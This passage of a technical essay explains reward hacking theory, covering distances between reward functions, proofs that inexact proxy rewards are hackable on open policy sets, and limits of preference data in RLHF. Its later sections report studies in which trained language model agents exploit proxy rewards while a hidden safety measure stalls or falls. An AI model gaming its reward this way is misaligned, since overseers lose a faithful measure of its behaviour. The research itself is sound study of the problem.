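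Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss, and point out that no distance can give one for every environment. For instance, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, the choice of policy may not matter, however different the rewards are. This argument doesn't apply to STARC distances, because each is specific to one environment.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which draws next states from the actual transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible steps can still affect DARD. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and the DARD distance between two rewards that differ only on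 impossible steps is positive.

Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

In large environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, using a version of STARC on which opposite rewards are 2 apart. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should have had distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates for a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negative of the true reward were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71, so the order was as expected. They think the estimates were too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes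 all the noise positive. Such estimates can help researchers choose between proxies, but they can't confirm that a proxy ranks all policies correctly.

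## Finite policy sets, where an inexact reward can be safe

Suppose the agent in the two-state process can follow only the four deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues give an example of a proxy reward with R(0,0) = 0, R(0,1) = 3, R(1,0) = 2 and R(1,1) = 1. Under this proxy, π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁ and π₁₀ have values 1, 1, 3 and 5, while their true values are 0.5, 1, 3.5 and 5. The proxy ties the two worst policies and puts every other pair in the true order, so it is unhackable on these four policies, although it is not equivalent to the true reward.

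Proxies like this exist for almost every finite policy set. Skalse and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added a missing condition. The corrected theorem holds in any environment:

If the visit counts of a finite set of policies do not all lie on one straight line, then for any reward function R₁ there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

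Since a finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, the theorem applies to the set of all of them. (Dynamics models have no such guarantee.)

### Stopping at the first tie

If R₁ is trivial, any non-trivial reward will do as R₂. Otherwise, R₂ can be found partway through a gradual change from R₁ to −R₁, which reverses every strict preference.

1. Each policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so it changes without jumps. A strict preference must therefore become a tie before it can reverse.
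2. The set has finitely many pairs of policies, so there is a first moment when one of R₁'s strict preferences becomes a tie. Let R₂ be the reward at that moment.
3. None of R₁'s strict preferences has reversed yet, so R₂ is unhackable with respect to R₁. One of them has become a tie, so R₂ is not equivalent to R₁.
4. If the route from R₁ to −R₁ avoids all trivial rewards, R₂ is also non-trivial.

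A straight line from R₁ to −R₁ does not work for the last step, because every reward is zero at its midpoint and all the policies tie at once.

To see that a detour exists, take three policies A, B and C whose visit counts are not on a line. A trivial reward must give all three the same value. This requires two independent equations, so the trivial rewards have at least two fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards. A set with that few dimensions can't block the route. Similarly, we can walk around a vertical pole in a room, because the pole has two fewer dimensions than the room, but a wall that spans the room has only one fewer and blocks us.

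In the kite, the true reward's arrow (a,b) is (5,−1), and the only trivial arrow is (0,0). We can avoid (0,0) by rotating the true reward's arrow 180 degrees to (−5,1) instead of shrinking it through zero.

If we turn the true arrow anticlockwise, the first tie is between π₀₀ and π₀₁, when b reaches zero. The proxy with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 has the arrow (4,0), so it gives the ranking with this tie. If we turn the arrow clockwise, the first tie is between π₁₁ and π₁₀, the two best policies. For example, the arrow (4,−2), with zero reward for staying in a state, gives the four policies the values −1, 0, 2 and 2.

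These are the only two rankings of the four policies that are safe, inexact and non-trivial. Making any of the other four pairs tie either reverses the order of another pair or ties all four policies. For instance, π₀₁ and π₁₁ tie only if a is zero. If b is then positive, π₀₀ rises above π₀₁, and if b is negative, π₁₀ falls below π₀₀.

The first safe ranking is more useful than the second because optimising it still leads to π₁₀. The second gives no reason to choose π₁₀ over π₁₁, although their true values differ by 1.5. The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but that proxy may tie policies at the top of the ranking.

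### Policies on a line

Now suppose the policies are π₀₁, π₁₀ and one that tosses a new coin at every step. The coin-tossing policy's visit counts are halfway between those of the other two, so every reward function gives it the average of their values. Either π₀₁ is worst and π₁₀ best, or the reverse, or all three tie. Any continuous change from a reward to its negative must therefore pass through a reward for which all three tie.

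*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the same thing happens whenever all the visit counts lie on a line. For a given reward, each policy's value is then a constant plus a slope times the policy's position on the line, so the sign of the slope determines the whole ranking. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either rank every pair of policies the same way or rank every pair with different visit counts in opposite orders. This applies to any choice between two policies, since two points always lie on a line.

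The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit counts. Skalse and colleagues reasoned that a trivial reward must give both policies the same value c, and treated this as two conditions on the reward. But c can be any number, so the only condition is that the two values are equal. One condition removes only one dimension, so the trivial rewards can form a hyperplane that separates R₁ from −R₁. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls the correction minor because sets of policies on a line are rare and easy to exclude.

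### Which rewards have a simplification

The theorem lets R₂ break ties that R₁ has. A simplification must keep all of R₁'s ties, so it may not exist even when an unhackable partner does. Skalse and colleagues give a test for this:

1. Group together the policies that have the same value under R₁.
2. In each group, choose one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of every other policy in the group.
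3. Let D′ be the number of linearly independent vectors among all these differences, and let D be the dimension of the policy set. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when D′ ≤ D − 2.

Vectors are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. Each independent difference in step 2 gives an equation that a simplification must satisfy, which leaves D − D′ dimensions of rewards that affect the ranking. If only one dimension remains, we can only rescale the reward, shrink it to zero or reverse it, and none of these gives a non-trivial simplification. If two or more remain, we can rotate the reward until a new tie appears, as in the proof above.

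Skalse and colleagues define D as the number of linearly independent vectors among the visit counts, which is 3 for the four policies of the two-state process. But the kite is flat, so the differences between these vectors include only two linearly independent ones.

The proxy with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 shows that D must be 2 in this example, not 3. It has one tie, between π₀₀ and π₀₁, so D′ is 1. If D were 3, the test would imply that this proxy has a further non-trivial simplification. But any simplification must keep the tie, which requires b to be zero, so its value is ax plus a constant. If a is positive, the ranking stays the same. If a is zero, all the policies tie, and if a is negative, the ranking reverses, so no further non-trivial simplification exists.

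The three policies on a line provide a second check. Their visit counts include two independent vectors, but their differences include only one. The true reward has no ties among them, so D′ is 0. Setting D to 2 would wrongly predict a simplification, while setting it to 1 correctly rules one out. This example also contradicts the paper's corollary that a reward with no ties on a finite set of at least two policies always has a non-trivial simplification. The corollary needs the same correction as the theorem.

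Work in geometry supports counting differences. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, study the orders in which a moving line or plane can meet a set of points. They take a line segment for the difference between each pair of points and add the segments together. The result is a solid shape whose faces correspond to the possible orderings. Moving all the points by the same amount does not change the shape, because their differences stay the same.

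For the four policies, the shape is a polygon with twelve corners and twelve sides. Each corner represents one of the twelve strict orderings that a reward can produce, each side represents an ordering with one tie, and the whole polygon represents the trivial ordering. Two sides meet at each corner, so every strict ordering has two non-trivial simplifications. The only larger face containing a side is the whole polygon, so an ordering with one tie simplifies only to the trivial ordering.

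The test also works for the cleaning robot if we replace visit counts with the list of rooms cleaned. The eight policies are the corners of a cube, so D is 3. With rewards (1, 2, 3), the only tie is between cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the other two rooms, so D′ is 1 and a simplification exists. One is (1, 1, 2), which keeps the tie and gives the attic and the bedroom the same reward. Another is (0, 1, 1), which gives no reward for the attic. The proxy (1, 1, 1) ties the three policies that clean a single room, so D′ is 2 and it has no non-trivial simplification.

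A single new tie can force many others. Suppose a designer doesn't care about the attic once the other rooms are clean, and so gives cleaning the bedroom and kitchen the same value as cleaning everything. The attic's reward must then be zero, so any two policies that differ only in the attic also tie. Skalse and colleagues compare this to flattening the cube into a square.

A reward is hard to simplify when its ties involve many different kinds of behaviour, but having many ties does not by itself prevent simplification. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side for the same reward, many of its policies come in tied pairs, but the difference in visit counts may be the same for every pair, in which case it counts only once towards D′.

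### Checking a given proxy

We can check whether a proxy is safe on a finite set by computing every policy's true and proxy values and comparing every pair of policies. The table does this for three proxies in the two-state process. Each row shows the gain from switching from a worse policy to a truly better one. Rewards are listed in the usual order, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1).

| Switch | True gain | Gain under (0, 3, 2, 1) | Gain under (0, 3, 2.1, 1) | Gain under (0, 0, 1, 1) |
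|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ to π₀₁ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| π₀₀ to π₁₁ | 3 | 2 | 1.95 | 1 |
| π₀₀ to π₁₀ | 4.5 | 4 | 4.05 | 0.5 |
| π₀₁ to π₁₁ | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| π₀₁ to π₁₀ | 4 | 4 | 4.1 | 0 |
| π₁₁ to π₁₀ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

A proxy is unhackable if its column has no negative numbers. The first proxy meets this condition. The second differs from the first by only 0.1 in one reward, but reverses the order of the two worst policies. The third, which is the faulty reward from the first section, reverses the order of the two best.

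We can check n policies for reversals without comparing all n(n−1)/2 pairs. We sort the policies by true value and work upwards, keeping track of the highest proxy value among the strictly worse policies. A reversal exists exactly when some policy's proxy value is below that maximum.

The main obstacle to checking every pair of policies is that the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million deterministic policies and about 550 billion pairs of them. With 32 states and 4 actions, the size of the random environments that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues used to compare reward distances, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ policies. Testing a random sample of pairs may find a reversal but can't rule one out.

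To find reversals without listing every policy, we could take a given policy and look for the policy with the highest proxy value among those that are no better under the true reward. This is a constrained optimisation problem, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that finding the best deterministic policy under a constraint on an expected total is NP-hard. The problem can be solved efficiently if policies can be randomised. The paper also gives an efficient method for finding approximate deterministic solutions, but these could miss a small reversal. This doesn't prove that checking a proxy is hard, because any reversal is enough to reject it, not just the largest.

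### Finding a safe proxy without the true reward

The proof starts from the true reward and changes it until a tie appears, but a designer who knew the true reward would not need a proxy. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a reward learned from data will be safe.

In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper, Joar Skalse calls the result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". He explains that a safe proxy on a finite set is essentially the true reward with a small perturbation.

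How much error is safe depends on whether the true reward has ties. Let g be the smallest positive difference between the true values of two policies in the set. If the proxy value of every policy is within g/2 of its true value, the proxy can't reverse any pair, because the two errors together are at most g. Suppose each room in the robot's house is truly worth 1, so g is 1. The proxy (1.1, 1, 0.9) is safe because its value for every policy is within 0.1 of the true value. It is inexact because it breaks the ties between single rooms. A designer who is indifferent between many policies and cares strongly about the remaining differences can therefore use an imprecise proxy.

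If the true reward has no ties, a small enough error leaves the ranking unchanged. To get a safe proxy that is not equivalent, we have to change the reward just enough to create a tie. In the two-state process, the true rewards are (0, 4, 1, 1). If we gradually raise the third one, the ranking of the four deterministic policies stays the same until that reward reaches 2, when π₀₀ and π₀₁ tie. Above 2, their order is reversed. A reward estimated from noisy data would almost never be exactly 2, so in practice it would give either the correct ranking or a reversal.

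The room for error also tends to shrink as the policy set grows. For the four deterministic policies, the arrow (a,b) can point anywhere within a range of about 27 degrees without reversing the ranking of any pair. The average range over all twelve strict orderings is 30 degrees. If we choose 100 policies from the kite so that no two lines joining them are parallel, there are 9,900 ranges, and their average width is less than 0.04 degrees.

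## Policy sets with mixtures or small variations

The proxy with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 is safe on the four deterministic policies of the two-state process, but not if the agent can also mix them. Suppose the agent follows π₁₀ with probability 9/16 and π₀₁ with probability 7/16. The proxy gives both policies their true values, 5 and 1, so the mixture's proxy value and true value are both 3.25. π₁₁ has a true value of 3.5 but a proxy value of 3. The proxy therefore ranks the mixture above π₁₁, even though π₁₁ is better.

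A stationary policy can produce the same visit counts as the mixture, which are (7/16, 9/16, 9/16, 7/16). The counts for each state add up to 1, so they are also the policy's action probabilities, and it switches states with probability 9/16 at every step. An agent that keeps track of time can produce the same counts without choosing actions at random. If it switches at the first and fourth steps and otherwise stays where it is, it makes 0.5 × (1 + 0.5³) = 9/16 discounted switches in each direction.

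Any probability between 1/2 and 5/8 produces a reversal, not just 9/16. The policies that the proxy wrongly ranks above π₁₁ fill an eighth of the kite's area.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every inexact proxy has this problem unless it is trivial:

If a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the policy set are equivalent on it.

The theorem holds in any finite decision process in which the agent can reach every state and has at least two actions. It makes no other assumption about the transition probabilities.

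### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The proof is short if the policy set contains all non-stationary policies, because these include mixtures. A mixture is a random choice, made at the start, of which policy to follow. An agent that remembers the past can reproduce it by taking each action with the probability that the mixture would take it, given the history so far. Let R₁ and R₂ be non-trivial and unhackable.

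1. Some policy B is best under both rewards. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the absence of reversals guarantees that one of them is the best deterministic policy under both. Every reward has a deterministic policy among its best, so this one is also the best overall. By the same argument, some policy W is worst under both.
2. Take any policy π. Under R₁, it ties with exactly one mixture of B and W. Let α be the probability of B in that mixture, and let β be the corresponding probability under R₂.
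3. Suppose α is less than β, and consider the mixture that follows B with a probability halfway between them. This probability is more than α, so R₁ ranks the mixture above π. It is less than β, so R₂ ranks the mixture below π. That is a reversal. If α is greater than β, the same mixture gives a reversal in the other direction, so α and β must be equal.

The number α is the distance of π's value from the lowest value, as a fraction of the gap between the lowest and highest values. Each policy has the same α under both rewards, so the values under R₂ are a positive affine transformation of the values under R₁, and both rewards rank the policies identically.

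We can use the proof to find reversals. In the two-state process, π₁₀ is best and π₀₀ is worst under both the true reward and the tied proxy, although π₀₀ ties for last under the proxy. On the scale from the worst value to the best, π₁₁ is two-thirds of the way up under the true reward and halfway up under the proxy. We choose a mixing probability midway between these fractions, 7/12. A mixture that follows π₁₀ with probability 7/12 and π₀₀ otherwise has a true value of 3.13, below the 3.5 of π₁₁, but a proxy value of 3.33, above the 3 of π₁₁.

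Skalse and colleagues note that this argument doesn't apply directly to stationary policies, because a mixture of two stationary policies is usually not stationary. But some stationary policy always has the same visit counts as the mixture, and using it in place of the mixture extends the proof to the set of all stationary policies. A smaller set may contain neither the mixture nor that stationary policy, so it needs a different proof.

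### Two level planes that cross

In an open set of policies, we can raise or lower each action probability slightly without leaving the set. Every policy in the set therefore takes every action with positive probability and visits every state. We can then recover a policy from its visit counts by division, so no two policies in the set have the same counts.

Nearby visit counts also come from nearby policies, because dividing the counts gives nearly the same action probabilities. If counts satisfy the flow equations and are close enough to those of a policy in an open set, they therefore belong to another policy in the set. This means that the visit counts of an open set fill a patch with as many dimensions as the region itself. Skalse and colleagues derive this from a theorem in topology called invariance of domain. In the two-state process, a small square of switching probabilities becomes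 a small four-sided patch of the kite.

Now let R₁ and R₂ be non-trivial and unhackable on a policy set that contains such a patch.

1. Choose a policy π inside the patch. The points with the same value as π under R₁ form a flat surface through π, called a level plane. In the kite it is a line. R₂ also has a level plane through π.
2. If the two planes differ, they cross at π and divide the patch into four wedges. In one wedge both values are higher than those of π, and in the opposite wedge both are lower. In each of the other two, one value is higher and the other is lower. Every point there belongs to a policy in the set, so there is a reversal. The planes must therefore be the same.
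3. Two linear functions with the same level plane differ only by a constant factor and an added constant. The factor can't be zero, because neither reward is trivial. It can't be negative either, because every improvement under one reward would then be a loss under the other. The values under R₂ are therefore a positive affine transformation of those under R₁.

In the kite, the level lines of the true reward and the tied proxy cross at an angle of about 11 degrees, so about 6% of directions from any policy inside the kite lead to a reversal. For the faulty proxy from the first section, which omits the reward of 4, about 19% of directions do.

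Because value is linear, the relation in step 3 extends from the patch to all policies. A non-trivial proxy that has no reversals on one patch, however small, must rank all policies correctly. So if a non-trivial proxy misranks any two policies, even by tying two unequal ones, it reverses some pair in every patch. Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy can make these reversals smaller, but it can't remove them.

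### Why a wrong tie leads to a reversal

When the options are separate, a proxy without reversals can still create and break ties. If mixtures are available, it can do neither. Two mixture-linear functions with the same ranking differ only by a positive affine transformation, and the theorem shows that this also holds for two non-trivial rewards with no reversals between them.

Suppose the proxy ties A and B, although A is truly better. If the proxy is non-trivial, it ranks some policy C above or below both.

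- If C is above them, mix a small chance of C into B. The proxy now ranks the mixture above A, but if the chance is small enough, the mixture is still truly worse than A.
- If C is below them, mix a small chance of C into A. The proxy now ranks the mixture below B, but if the chance is small enough, the mixture is still truly better than B.

Broken ties lead to reversals in the same way, with the two rewards exchanged.

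In the cleaning robot example, when every room is truly worth 1, the proxy (1, 1, 0) ignores the kitchen but is still safe on the eight original policies. It stops being safe if the robot can also clean the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten. That policy is worth 1.1 per day under both rewards. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen every day is worth 2 under the true reward but only 1 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks it lower.

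Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true reward is a smooth bell curve over positions and the proxy is a step function. The two rewards rank two options differently, staying at one position or taking an even chance of moving to either of two others, even though the step function looks like a simplification of the bell curve.

These examples bear on the common hope that a designer can write a reward function for a narrow task and leave out everything else that people value. Skalse and colleagues point out that a narrow reward, treated as a proxy for those broader values, will always be hackable on the set of all policies, so a reward function must encode the broader values or risk hacking. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because their definition is so strict.

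Summaries of the theorem often leave out part of it. Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that "two reward functions can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", but a non-constant true reward and twice that reward are also unhackable. Laidlaw and colleagues write that an unhackable proxy must be a multiple of the true reward, which leaves out trivial proxies.

Potential shaping also makes the words "constant" and "multiple" too narrow. In the two-state process, the reward (1, 3, −3, −1) is trivial but not constant, and the proxy (1, 7, −2, 0) is equivalent to the true reward but not a multiple of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids these problems by stating the theorem the other way round, that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of rewards is hackable on any policy set that contains an open set.

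### From four policies to all of them

A reversal in one policy set is also a reversal in every set that contains those policies, so adding policies can never make a proxy safer. The table shows the tied proxy in several policy sets. Each pair of numbers gives a policy's true value and then its proxy value.

| Policy set | Truly better policy | Policy that the proxy prefers |
|---|---|---|
| the four deterministic policies | no reversal | no reversal |
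| the four, plus all mixtures of π₀₀ and π₀₁ | no reversal | no reversal |
| the four, plus all mixtures of π₀₁ and π₁₀ | π₁₁ (3.5, 3) | the 9/16 mixture (3.25, 3.25) |
| nearly deterministic policies | π₀₁ (1, 1) | π₀₀ with a 1% chance of leaving state 0 (0.57, 1.06) |
| nearly optimal policies | always leaves state 0, leaves state 1 with probability 0.7 (4.67, 4.56) | leaves state 0 with probability 0.85, always leaves state 1 (4.53, 4.58) |

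The sets in the second and third rows are infinite but have no volume, because the mixtures of two policies form only a line segment. The theorem doesn't cover such sets. Skalse and colleagues show by example that they can be safe or unsafe, but don't have a complete rule for telling which.

The mixing proof does give a partial rule. Suppose a set contains all mixtures of P and Q, and a third policy whose true value lies strictly between theirs. The proxy avoids a reversal only if the third policy is the same fraction of the way from P to Q in proxy value as in true value. If the proxy ties P and Q, it must tie the third policy with them. The rule doesn't constrain the proxy in the second row, because the mixtures have true values from 0.5 to 1 and no other policy's true value falls strictly between these. The proxy in the third row breaks the rule, because π₁₁ is 5/8 of the way from π₀₁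 to π₁₀ in true value but only halfway in proxy value.

Because of this comparison, if the set contains only π₁₁ and the mixtures of π₀₁ and π₁₀, the arrow of every non-trivial unhackable proxy must point in the same direction as the true one. An open set is therefore sufficient to rule out inexact proxies, but not necessary.

A segment can also be unsafe by itself. Fixing the probability of leaving state 0 and varying the probability of leaving state 1 gives a straight segment across the kite. If the fixed probability is 0, the tied proxy gives every policy on the segment the same value. If it is above 1/4, the proxy ranks every pair correctly. If it is between 0 and 1/4, the proxy reverses every pair. For example, if the agent leaves state 0 with probability 0.1, then as its probability of leaving state 1 rises from 0 to 1, the proxy value rises from 1.36 to 1.57 and the true value falls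 from 1.45 to 1.14.

**Nearly deterministic policies.** A trained agent may almost always take its preferred action, so we could consider only policies that, in each state, take some action with probability at least δ, for some δ < 1. With δ = 0.99, these policies form four small patches at the corners of the kite. Each patch contains an open set, so the theorem applies.

The resulting reversals can be large, even though every policy is close to a deterministic one. The tied proxy gives π₀₀ and π₀₁ the same value. A variant of π₀₀ that occasionally leaves state 0 has a slightly higher proxy value than π₀₁ but a far lower true value. Switching from π₀₁ to this variant lowers the true value by 0.43, almost the full difference between π₀₁ and π₀₀.

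**Nearly optimal policies.** A good learning algorithm is unlikely to end with a policy of low proxy value, so we might ignore such policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider the policies whose value is within some ε of the highest. This set also contains an open set, because a small change to a nearly optimal policy's action probabilities changes its value only slightly. The table's last row uses true values and an ε of 0.5.

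If the set contains only policies within ε of the highest true value, no reversal within it can lose more than ε. But a designer who doesn't know the true reward can only select policies by their proxy value, which doesn't limit the loss in true value. Under the faulty proxy from the first section, the policies within 0.1 of the highest proxy value have true values between 3 and 3.8, while the best policy has a true value of 5.

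The policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set within the set of all stationary policies. Adding non-stationary policies changes nothing for reward proxies, because it adds no new visit counts.

A computer stores probabilities with limited precision, so it can represent only finitely many stationary policies, and some inexact proxy is safe on them. But the error such a proxy can have shrinks as the precision increases.

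### Reversals that training may not reach

Real training visits only a tiny share of these policies, and the theorem does not show that training will encounter a reversal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

For example, suppose training on the tied proxy gradually adjusts the two switching probabilities, always in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. From any starting point, the true value also rises, and training ends at π₁₀, the policy with the highest true value. Raising the probability of leaving state 0 increases both values. Raising the probability of leaving state 1 can lower the true value, but only when the probability of leaving state 0 is below 1/4. In that range, training raises the probability of leaving state 0 faster than it changes the probability of leaving state 1, and the gain from the first change outweighs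 any loss from the second.

This depends on the agent being free to change both probabilities. If an engineer caps the probability of leaving state 0 at 0.1, perhaps as a precaution, training soon reaches the cap. After that, training can increase the proxy value only by raising the probability of leaving state 1, which lowers the true value. Whether the proxy is harmful therefore depends on the training set-up.

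Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies for several environments led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to matter for safety in practice.

Some evidence suggests that training stays on a narrow path while it goes well. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tracked the main directions in which a model's parameters changed during training. These directions changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. When the researchers restricted training to directions taken from a clean reference, the models began exploiting shortcuts later and performed better on mathematical reasoning tasks. A narrow path has no volume, so the theorem doesn't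 rule out a safe inexact proxy along it. But the method only delayed the hacking, and it requires a clean reference.

Other evidence suggests that capable agents do reach the reversals. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the reward that agents are trained on with a hidden measure of safety. Training reliably raised the visible reward, but the hidden measure failed to improve and sometimes fell. The paper attributes this to optimising a proxy with a capable model and argues that better exploration is unlikely to solve it. Strictly, a reversal occurred only when the hidden measure fell. An unhackable proxy could also cause the hidden measure to stall, because it may rank one policy above another when the two are equal under the true reward.

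Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable." They recommend using them only to find a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying it. Such a test can show whether that policy is good enough, even if the proxy that produced it ranks many others wrongly.

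## Proxies learned from comparisons

Developers of language models rarely write a reward function by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to many such choices. Each choice shows only which answer the person preferred, not by how much, but training uses averages of the fitted reward.

A language model is a policy for a one-step decision process. The prompt is the starting state and the answer is the action. A model's value is the reward of its answers, averaged over prompts and the randomness in the answers.

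### When the order of answers is enough

Suppose a program generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. It will keep the same answer under any reward that ranks the answers correctly, so an ordinal scale is enough. Each prompt can have its own scale, because the program never compares answers to different prompts.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a learned reward only has to be order-consistent, meaning a strictly increasing function of the true reward. This allows simpler training methods. For example, they train a classifier to predict, for each answer separately, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the reward.

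Order is also enough if training can set the answer to each prompt independently, since the best model then gives the best answer every time. In practice, all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test prompts while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward function. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which an order-consistent reward can get wrong.

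Developers also usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which keeps its answers partly random. This makes the model a lottery over answers, so the proxy needs an interval scale even for a single prompt.

### Opposite preferences, identical comparisons

In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B improves the wording of answers to two other prompts. The correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, so A is far better, even though B wins two comparisons out of three.

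They prove that no algorithm can always choose the most preferred of the available models if it receives only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof needs just two models and two prompts:

1. Suppose A and B are the only available models. A gives the better answer to one prompt, B gives the better answer to the other, and they agree everywhere else.
2. One possible developer cares more about the prompt where A is better, and so prefers A. Another cares more about the prompt where B is better, and so prefers B. Both rank the answers to each prompt in the same way.
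3. The two developers produce identical comparisons, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both. That model is wrong for one of them.

Collecting more comparisons or asking about lotteries over the answers to one prompt does not help, since the two developers can agree on both. The lottery questions would give each prompt an interval scale, but each scale would have its own unit.

Whitfill and Slocum also show what a ranking of all models would determine. Two rewards rank every model identically exactly when

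r₁(x,y) = a·r₂(x,y) + b(x)

for every prompt x and answer y. Here a is one positive number for all prompts, and b(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. The offset b(x) is free because every model has to answer every prompt, so it changes all their values equally. To see why nothing else is free, recall that two rewards with the same ranking give values that differ by a positive affine transformation. If we change a model's answer to one prompt only, r₁ must change by a times as much as r₂, which leaves only a term that depends on the prompt.

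We can therefore meaningfully say that one prompt's answer improved more than another's, but not that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to the other. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers across prompts because the gaps between them are larger on average, so annotators make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect ranking of all answers to all prompts would not show which improvement is larger.

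If people ranked whole models, including mixtures of models, their comparisons would determine the reward as far as the formula allows. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide between two models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, estimate how much value can be lost because of the missing information. They assume that a model has already learned m strategies, that further training only decides which strategy to use for each query, and that the model cannot distinguish some queries from others. For any training algorithm, even with unlimited error-free comparisons, there is some true utility under which the best attainable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m.

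Good compromises are especially at risk. The table gives an example similar to theirs, in which a model must use one strategy for all three queries.

| Query | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total but is never the best, and it loses to A on two of the three queries. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, every comparison would come out the same and C would have the lowest total.

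Zhao and colleagues think this happens to careful reasoning. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and chose two correct answers to each, only one of which went back over earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Going back over steps can correct a wrong answer to a hard question, but it looks like clutter when both answers are right.

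### Distances from choice frequencies

The usual way to get distances from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that people choose A over B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]),

so that r(A) − r(B) = ln[p/(1−p)]. If 73% of people choose A, the difference is 1. If 88% do, it is 2, and if 99% do, it is 4.6. The model also makes predictions that can fail. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time.

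Sun and colleagues set out assumptions that lead to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal error to the utility of each answer, and picks the answer with the higher sum. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every pair of answers. (A normal distribution gives a similar model, due to Thurstone.)

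The differences are measured in units of the spread of the errors, so they are comparable across prompts only if that spread is the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies measure how reliably people notice an improvement, which need not match its importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and safe medical advice to plainly dangerous advice. If 99% choose the better answer in both cases, both improvements count as a difference of 4.6. Correcting a medical error that most annotators overlook would count for less than correcting the spelling mistake.

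Choice frequencies also don't determine which function of the fitted reward is the true utility. Zhao and colleagues consider people who choose A with probability u(A)/[u(A) + u(B)], where u is utility. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = ln u, so the same choices are consistent with a true utility of either r or eʳ. These two utilities rank the answers alike but can rank lotteries over them differently. Multiplying every utility for one query by ten would not change any choice frequency, so we can't infer from the choices which queries matter most. In this case, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss factor grows at least in proportion to m.

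Even if the Bradley–Terry model is right, reward learning has little data on each pair of answers. A public leaderboard ranked 130 language models using over 1.7 million comparisons, but in reward learning, as Sun and colleagues point out, a given answer usually appears in only one comparison. How often people prefer one answer to another therefore has to be estimated from similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do this, and that its reward differences approach the true ones as data accumulate, if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward is smooth enough. The guarantee is weakest for pairs on which almost everyone agrees, because the difference between 99% and 99.9% agreement is hard to detect but changes the reward gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

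Sun and colleagues are therefore right about choosing among finished answers to one prompt, where the distances between scores don't matter. But when one model is trained on many prompts, Whitfill and Slocum's objection holds unless the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions about errors are true.

### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers directly for the distance between two answers, stated as the most they would pay to get the better one rather than the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then fit the reward so that the difference in reward between two answers matches the stated amount.

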